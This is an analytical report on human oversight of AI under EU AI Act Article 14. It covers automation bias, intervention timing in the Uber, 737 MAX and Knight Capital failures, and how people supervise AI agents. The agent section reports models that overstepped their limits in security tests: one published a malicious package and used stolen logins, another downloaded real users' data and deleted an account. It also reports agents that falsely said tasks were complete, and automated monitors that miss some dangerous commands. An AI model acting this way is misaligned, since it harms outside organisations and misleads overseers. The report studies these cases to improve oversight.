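Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but the figures do not show how many of these mistakes they would have made without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that experts can approve an AI's errors, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals.

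Experienced reviewers are sometimes less swayed by an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. With so few readers, the result may not hold elsewhere.

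The type of error may matter as much as experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. But they correctly dismissed more of the cases where the tool raised a false alarm (39%, up from 21%). The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these are not normal error rates.

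If people checking faces behave similarly, Article 14(5) covers the type of error that is easier for them to catch. It requires two people to examine each match the deployer wants to act on, and they may be fairly good at rejecting false ones. Nobody has to examine the faces that the system failed to match. Likewise, if an aid office requires human approval only for refusals, nobody has to review the decisions to grant aid.

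### Time and effort

A person who must approve an output may also be short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first by themselves and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a previously correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Under time pressure, the experts relied more heavily on the AI's figure, which made these errors larger but not more frequent.

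Small differences in effort can also affect a reviewer's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. Many approval screens create the same problem by letting a caseworker approve a refusal with one click but requiring a written paragraph to reject it. An office that wants honest approvals should make approving and rejecting equally easy, or ask for reasons in both cases.

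Training is the usual remedy, and Article 14(5) requires it, but it may not be enough. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

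### Judging before seeing the output

Having a reviewer decide before she sees the AI's output could keep a recommendation from distorting her judgement. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 doctors in the United States, randomly assigned to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better.

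This result is disappointing for the judge-first approach, but the trial did not directly test oversight. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so the trial mainly measured how well they used good advice and gave them few chances to catch bad advice. The AI's opinion in the judge-first group also may not have been independent, because doctors pasted their own answers into the system and its analysis showed signs of following those answers.

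*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method rather than testing it in a live trial. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer to fake news, and compared the method with the usual arrangement of giving a person AI advice. The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

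However, when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, the independent method was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. People whose own correct judgement conflicted with wrong AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person in the independent method, who broke the tie, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a second person may make the same mistake. The independent method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and the second person sided with it much more often when it was right.

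Its average accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide whether a benefits office should use it. In the office with 200 proposed refusals a day, the two caseworkers already had only about four minutes per file when they had to sign each one. If they judge every file without seeing the rating and disagree with the system on a third of them, as people did on average in the datasets, they need about 266 reviews a day, with roughly three minutes for each.

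The office could avoid the second review by granting aid whenever the caseworker and the system disagree, and this might also be the better rule. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. If that held here, granting aid after a disagreement would be a mistake 62% of the time. Under the penalties from the threshold example (1 for a wrongful grant, 9 for a wrongful refusal), the average penalty would be 0.62. If the file went instead to a second caseworker who performs like the tiebreakers in the data, the average penalty would be about 2.3, including the review. Most of that would come from eligible people whom the second caseworker wrongly refuses. An office that considers wrongful refusals this serious would do better to refuse only when a caseworker and the system have separately reached that answer.

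## Can a person watching a running system intervene in time?

Under prior approval, an output has no effect until a person approves it, however long that takes. In real-time oversight, the system keeps running while a person watches it, so intervening helps only if she does it soon enough. Whether she can depends partly on how much time she needs compared with how much she has.

### The time condition

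The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The system then needs time to stop or change course. All of this has to fit into the time between the fault and the harm:

*notice + understand + decide + act + stop < time from fault to harm*

Suppose an overseer needs 2 seconds to notice a fault, 5 to understand it, 1 to decide and 1 to press a button, and the system stops 1 second later. In those 10 seconds, a car that keeps going at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 300 metres, and a system that makes 50 decisions a second makes 500. These figures are only illustrative, and 1 second is too short a stopping time for the car, which would need more than three seconds of hard braking.

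If each of the 500 decisions harms someone at once, the overseer can't prevent those 500 harms but can still protect the next 500 people. A stop function can therefore be worth having even if it can't prevent the first harms. A provider that relies on one should make clear whether it expects the overseer to prevent the first harms or only later ones.

The time starts when the fault occurs, whether or not anyone has seen it. If the overseer checks a dashboard once a minute, noticing takes 30 seconds on average and up to 60, so a faster button makes almost no difference. The most promising place to save time is often the 5 seconds for understanding. The overseer can stop the system first and diagnose the fault later, which halves the total to 5 seconds, but only if stopping is safe whatever the fault turns out to be.

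### What is a safe state?

Article 14(4)(e) requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. It sets no time limit and leaves the provider to work out what "safe" means for its product.

A stop button may fail when someone needs it if the faulty program has to process the button press. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls a malfunctioning stop button a "pseudo-option", because the person only seems to have influence over the system.

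The state the system enters after someone intervenes may also be dangerous. If an insulin pump has been delivering too much, halting it for a while is sensible. But a patient whose body makes no insulin can become seriously ill within hours of the supply stopping. If the pump has lost its glucose readings, a low, steady rate that the doctor chose in advance may be safer than no insulin. The manufacturer therefore has to plan for different faults, and the patient may need time to understand which one has occurred before choosing what to do.

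A car that stops in the fast lane has halted, but not in a safe state. Stopping an office system can create the same problem. If the aid system also renews existing payments each month, freezing everything would cut off people the fault had not affected. A better design would hold back new refusals and keep paying current recipients.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Official investigations of three failures give figures for parts of the time condition. In each case, a company relied on people to step in while an automatic system was running. Article 14 would not normally cover any of the three systems, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft largely to separate laws and does not list share trading as high-risk. Not all of the systems used AI.

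In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
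| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

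Allowing 2.1 seconds for a full stop, the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. This estimate is cautious because a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian. An operator watching the road could probably have met the time condition, but not one waiting for the alert.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

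The NTSB's investigation summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, lists the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the collision, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing its operators. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the collision with that braking active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17.

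### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 although their crews were not distracted. In both, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise this as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and respond within four seconds.

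Boeing had evidence that this could be too optimistic. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one pilot in a 2012 simulator test responded in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the danger of a slow response, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA's guidance was also based on pilots reacting quickly, and an international review panel could find no studies to support that assumption.

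The tests were also easier than a real failure. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

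Both crews acted quickly. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain began to correct the first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended. But MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot stopped correcting it. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The crashes killed 346 people. Both crews' reaction times would have looked good if measured only up to their first action, although neither crew had brought the problem under lasting control.

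The aircraft had something close to a stop button, a pair of switches that cut off the electric motor driving the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew had used them the day before the first crash and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance. The switches stopped MCAS but did not leave the aircraft in a safe state, because the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level and could no longer correct the balance electrically. The flight data suggest that the crew later turned the switches back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

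### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, had far more time to notice its fault than either crew. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers in July 2012. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders to fill customer orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

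The first automatic e-mail pointing to the error went out at about 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight's systems sent 97 such e-mails before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's trading limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the cause while the firm stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders.

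At that rate, the server made roughly 1,500 trades a second. If the losses had built up evenly, the overseer from the first example, who needs 10 seconds, would have let through about 15,000 trades and $1.7 million in losses, less than half a percent of what Knight lost. Stopping first and diagnosing later would have been much better here.

### How long does it take to take over?

Researchers have measured reaction times most thoroughly in automated driving, usually in simulators. They ask a driver to take back control and time the first response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies. The average response time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration,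 and more slowly when holding a phone or another device.

Takeover times vary partly because of urgency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest driver took more than 25 seconds.

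The Uber operator reacted as quickly as usual when she got a clear request to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

These figures are easy to misuse because a driver can grab the wheel before she knows what is happening. Gaube and colleagues make situational awareness a condition for a safe handover, but the usual takeover time does not measure it. The figures also count from a request to take over, and an overseer who has to discover the fault herself will generally need longer.

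### Time limits in trading and vehicle rules

Unlike Article 14, some sector rules set time limits in seconds. The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, require a trading firm's monitoring system to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

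Knight's server would still have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and a kill function cannot cancel a completed trade. The standards therefore also require automatic limits on orders before they reach the market, including limits on price, value and volume. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. A working limit of this kind could have stopped Knight's server before anyone understood the fault.

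UN Regulation No 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically, mainly on motorways, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

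Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but some drivers in the experiments needed longer. The regulation covers these cases by requiring the car to reach a safer state when the driver does nothing. The car must also check that the driver is available, for example by monitoring her eye movements or her use of the controls, so that it detects a sleeping driver before an emergency.

The trading standards and the vehicle regulation both give people a way to intervene, but neither relies on a person always reacting in time. This is the most useful lesson for a provider under Article 14, although their figures don't apply to an aid system or an insulin pump.

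### Bainbridge's argument

All these calculations assume that the overseer is paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this is unrealistic when faults are rare. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine's work. The person can't verify each step at the machine's speed and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

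Bainbridge also drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which suggested that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Someone who rarely controls a process by hand also gradually loses that skill, but has to take over when the situation is most unusual.

More reliable technology can make it harder for a person to intervene in time. The NTSB's Tempe report cites research showing that people are poorer at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for faults. If a system has one serious fault in 10,000 hours, an overseer who works 1,600 hours a year will see one about every six years, so she will get little practice at catching them.

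This is a strong argument against relying on unaided watching, but "impossible" goes too far as a general description. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that operators have identified automation errors in some studies, but warns that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An overseer also may not need to check every step. The Uber operator could have seen the pedestrian without knowing how the software classified objects. Intervening is harder when the person cannot see the fault, as with a wrong blood reading.

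### Can better working conditions solve the problem?

Alerts have the best evidence. The takeover studies show that sounds and vibrations speed up responses, and the Uber operator's three-second takeover is consistent with this. But an alert only helps if the system can detect the fault. An alarm on the pump, like a dose limit, fails if it depends on the faulty blood readings, so it needs a separate source of data.

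Too many alerts also cause problems, as the 737 MAX pilots found, and false ones lead people to ignore alerts. But companies can overestimate this problem. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

Another approach is to show overseers artificial faults so that they encounter faults more often. In airport security, Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately notifies screeners if they miss one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert, but does not report how much it improves the detection of real threats. Its checklist suggests regularly injecting artificial anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond, provided the tests do not harm anyone or impair the operators'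 work.

Even if the tests did not improve the overseer's attention, they would show whether the overseer can do the job. Suppose a benefits office adds 50 fictitious applications with obviously wrong refusals, and its caseworkers stop 35 before the letters would go out. The office can then estimate that they catch about 70% of such errors, with a range of 56% to 81% because the sample is small. Real errors may be less obvious, so the caseworkers could catch a smaller share of them. For a car on a public road, the tests would have to take place in a simulator.

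There is less evidence for limits on workload. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum quota for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. Uber later limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat, with a break after two. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented the crash in Tempe, which happened 39 minutes after the car entered public roads. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor, and the operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the drive.

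Two of Uber's other changes addressed the problem more directly. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds, so a chime might well have sounded before the pedestrian came into view. The NTSB considered the changes a beginning but did not measure their effect.

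The checklist also recommends measuring operators' average reaction time. This is better than assuming it, as Boeing did, but an average can hide slow responses. If five overseers have 8 seconds to intervene and take 3, 3, 4, 4 and 16 seconds, their average of 6 seconds is within the limit, but one of them is far too late. The provider should look at the slowest responses and test ordinary staff, without warning, with all the alarms that a real fault would set off.

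If the slowest responses are still too slow, the provider can give people more time to respond. Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph after the crash, so a car takes 80% longer to cover the same distance. A benefits office can similarly send its letters once a day instead of immediately, but doses from an insulin pump can't be delayed as long.

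## When should a person step in if an AI agent takes many actions in a row?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as a database, an e-mail account or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) explains that an agent meets the Act's general definition of an AI system and that its use determines whether it is high-risk. Article 14 therefore covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that summarises meetings, even if both run on the same software.

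A deployer can unexpectedly become responsible for designing the oversight itself. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, a benefits office that bought a general-purpose agent for e-mail and scheduling would take on these duties if it started using the agent to decide who keeps receiving aid. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell such agents either to exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and technically, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

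### How many actions are in one task?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, which suggests roughly 40 actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who approves the goal of a task therefore leaves most of the steps to the agent.

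Most actions an AI agent takes are harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would still have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which means that many tasks will contain none and some will contain several.

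### One benefit file, step by step

Nannini and colleagues describe three kinds of oversight that an agent may need: retrospective review of its actions, real-time oversight, and continuous monitoring of the whole system.

In their view, reviewing an action afterwards is not enough by itself if the action is irreversible and the provider's risk assessment finds that this leaves an unacceptable risk. The provider should then build in confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and settings that let the deployer choose which steps the agent may take alone. They count confirmation as real-time oversight, though it means approving a single step before the agent takes it.

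A person doesn't need to approve a low-risk action, even if it can't be undone. For example, an automatic letter confirming that an application has arrived can't be unsent, but a mistake in it would rarely do much harm.

Suppose an AI agent at the benefits office finds that a recipient's income has risen above the limit. It handles her file in five steps, and the table lists a suggested check for each.

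| Step | Can the office undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Read her income records | Reading changes nothing in the file, but the office cannot undo a breach of privacy | Managers limit in advance which records the agent can open |
| Draft a letter ending the aid | Yes | None until the agent is ready to send it |
| Send the letter | No, the office can only send a correction | A caseworker confirms first |
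| Stop the payment | Yes, until the next payment date; after that, the arrears may come too late for the rent | A caseworker confirms first |
| Delete her old file | Only if the office has kept a copy | Managers block deletion, or the system archives the file instead |

The caseworker should confirm the letter and the stopped payment together, since both carry out the same decision (which data protection law may require a person to make anyway). If she confirmed them separately, she could approve the letter, then notice a mistake and refuse to stop the payment. The recipient would then get a letter ending aid that she is still entitled to.

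The time available for each check depends heavily on which steps a person must confirm. Suppose the agent handles 100 files a day with 40 actions each, and two caseworkers have 14 hours between them. If they had to approve every action, they would have less than 13 seconds for each. If they confirmed only the last three steps in the table, they would have nearly three minutes for each. If deletion were blocked and the letter and payment were combined into one decision, they would have more than eight minutes for each file.

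### Holding only the steps that depend on an approval

An agent can continue some of its work while it waits for an answer. Nannini and colleagues propose control software that traces how the planned steps depend on one another, suspends those that need the result of the held step and lets the others continue. While the caseworker considers whether to end the aid, the agent could start on the next file.

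They also want the software to check each suspended step against current information before it goes ahead. Suppose the agent proposes the stop on Monday, the recipient sends a new payslip on Tuesday, and the caseworker approves the stop on Thursday without having seen the payslip. The software should detect the change and return the case to her.

But their test for what to hold seems too narrow. They would suspend only steps that directly use the held action's output. Deleting the old file doesn't use any data from the payment stop, so it could go ahead. But the caseworker may need the file to make her decision, and the office would need it if the recipient appealed. Requiring confirmation before high-impact actions would prevent the deletion only if someone had classified it as high-impact. It would be safer to also hold any step that removes evidence or makes the pending decision harder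 to reverse.

Someone should check separately that an undo function has worked. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. If the office tells the agent to restart a payment, someone should confirm in the payment system that the payment has restarted.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on approvals come from the companies that sell agents, and mostly concern programming. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions that OpenAI's agent, Codex, took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within an area where the agent could act freely. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user if approval were manual. OpenAI had a second AI system review them instead, and it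 sent three back to the user.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, frequent interruptions lead some users to switch to a mode that enforces no limits, or to write very broad exceptions. Others approve commands without fully understanding them. A strict approval rule can therefore leave an organisation with less oversight than a less strict one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives similar figures. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and 25% of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

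An experiment by the company is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had little to lose in a test environment, so people might take more care with their own projects. But it is hard to explain the decline during a session by the low stakes, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

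Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes independently about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely, but points out that the check misses 11%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

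For a high-risk system, an automated check can't replace the human overseer, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. But it can select which actions a person sees. As with automatic refusals, someone should also review a random sample of the actions it approves, such as the 713 that the second system approved in OpenAI's sample.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan before starting work, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many users may have preferred another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often they caught something dangerous. But the difference suggests that a caseworker would give more thought to one proposal to end someone's aid than to 40 small requests about the same file.

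Experienced users also supervise differently. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the agent's work between one instruction and the next stop) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

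That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting make it weaker evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but we can't tell from the figures how closely users watched during the other 91% of turns.

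Some people now run more agents than they can watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex in June 2026. Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point during a week. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours. Someone who watched one agent at a time for an eight-hour working day would see about 11% of those 71 hours. Such heavy use isn't yet typical, as about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time.

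### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Article 14 would not normally cover such tests, since they are not a high-risk use under the Act. The incidents are still useful because Anthropic kept detailed records of what the agents did and when people noticed.

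Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes runs in which a model actively worked for 10 to 34 hours and took up to about 2,000 actions without human involvement. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were nearly identical. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

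These two runs left very different amounts of time to intervene. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish the package until about action 1,400. If its actions were evenly spread, someone who checked once an hour would have had at least seven chances to stop it. Opus 4.7 began downloading user data about 25 actions after finding the real company, and deleted the account about 70 actions after that. On the same assumption, a person had roughly 7 to 25 minutes from when it found the company to prevent the download and 30 to 90 minutes to prevent the deletion, so an hourly check would probably have come too late to protect the data.

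According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed it until July. The company began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August. The records existed all along, so the delay was mainly because nobody had examined them.

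By then, only some of the damage could be corrected. PyPI's own security systems had removed the package after about an hour, which prevented further installations, but 15 systems had already run it. A company can replace stolen login details and may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup, but it can't make data confidential again after an outsider has copied it.

The fourth incident also shows why an agent needs a working way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after its target became unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times, then entered an outside system. When Anthropic replayed part of a different incident and gave the model a way to end the task, the model ended it every time within four turns of losing its target. A benefits office should make sure that an agent's request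 to stop either halts it or reaches a caseworker.

### Approve each action or set limits in advance?

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company would benefit from such rules, but its argument is reasonable given the testers' results.

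Baum and Laux give a different reason to rely less on approval. They suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct them as they go, but that limits set in advance could still work. For example, a rule that an agent can never delete a file protects files however many actions the agent takes.

Nannini and colleagues also want firm limits, but don't think they are enough. A limit determines which types of action an agent may take, but it doesn't ensure that the right person has judged a permitted action with serious consequences. The benefits agent needs permission to stop payments because some recipients are no longer eligible. Whether this recipient is still eligible depends on her circumstances.

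They would therefore adjust the check to each case. A brief confirmation may be enough if the recipient's income is €900 over the limit, but if it is only €3 over, the person should look more closely at how the agent calculated it. They acknowledge that no existing control software fully does this.

Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, a closed area in which an agent can act freely, as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability. The limits still have to be in the software that controls access, because instructions are much weaker and the agent can disregard them. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if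 it came three turns earlier.

The two approaches work best on different actions, and companies already combine them. OpenAI requires Codex to run inside a sandbox and has an automated reviewer approve routine requests, while some higher-risk actions still wait for a person to review them. A benefits office could block deletion, let the agent read and draft within limits, and have a caseworker confirm any decision to end aid. Article 14 appears to allow this, since it requires measures that match the risks rather than the same check for every action.

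Both approaches can still miss harm that occurs outside the agent. Suppose the agent changes an income figure in the recipient's record, a permitted step that anyone can reverse. On the 28th of the month, the office's ordinary payment program reads the new figure and stops her aid. The agent never tried to stop a payment, so no limit applied and no caseworker received a request. To prevent this, the office has to find out how its other systems use the agent's changes, and have a caseworker confirm the new figure before the payment program uses it.

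## What can review by the organisation after the event put right?

A benefits office can look for wrong refusals that nobody stopped in time without waiting for complaints. It can read a sample of old decisions, compare results across groups of applicants, trace a fault to its cause and reopen the affected cases, and it can suspend the system in the meantime. Such reviews can find errors that no check on a single decision would reveal, but finding an error late is often not enough to put it right.

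### Reading a sample of old decisions

In its May 2026 checklist, the EDPS recommends that institutions analyse a defined share of their decision logs, for example 10%. The sample should include different outcomes, so an aid office would read some approvals as well as refusals.

If the office sends 200 refusals a day, a 10% sample gives reviewers 20 to read. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, they have about an 18% chance of drawing a wrong one on any day and a 63% chance over a five-day week. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the weekly chance is about 10%. Reviewers also have to recognise the error, so their chances of catching one are lower.

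Reviewing the sample directly helps only the people in it. The other 180 refusals stand unless the reviewers find a fault that leads the office to reopen them. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds doubtful decisions sooner, but the office still needs some random checks to catch mistakes the system made with high confidence.

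### What a single case cannot show

Suppose the aid system decides 1,000 applications in a month, 800 from people with steady pay and 200 from people whose pay varies. It treats the pay on each applicant's latest payslip as their usual monthly income. A caseworker who reads a single refusal sees an income above the limit, so the decision looks correct.

The office then compares the two groups. Because their refusal rates differ, it checks 40 refusals from each group against a full year of payslips.

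| | Steady pay | Varying pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 |
| Refusals | 160 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| Refusals checked against payslips | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals among those checked | 2 (5%) | 14 (35%) |
| Estimated wrong refusals in the whole group | 8 | 28 |
| Refusal rate without the wrong refusals | 19% | 26% |

The difference in refusal rates was a reason to check the payslips, which showed that the system was making far more mistakes in one group. The difference alone did not prove that anything was wrong, since people with varying pay might exceed the limit more often, and some of the gap remains once the errors are removed.

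A 10% sample of the month's refusals would have contained about 24 files, including three or four wrong refusals. Even a reviewer who asked for the payslips might have thought these errors were unrelated.

The office still has to find out why the errors happened. The EDPS checklist recommends a set procedure for root-cause analysis after a failure, and the 2025 paper warns against simply blaming the person who missed the error. In this example the cause is the payslip rule, which would keep producing wrong refusals no matter how carefully the caseworkers read the files.

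Once it knows the cause, the office can reopen the other 40 refusals of people with varying pay. If the error rate is the same among them, it will have found 30 of the month's 36 wrong refusals by reading 120 of the 240 files. At 20 minutes per file, that takes 40 hours instead of 80. The remaining six are among the steady-pay refusals that nobody has reread. The office also has to check earlier refusals, back to the month when the system began using the payslip rule. The checklist has no item on reopening past cases.

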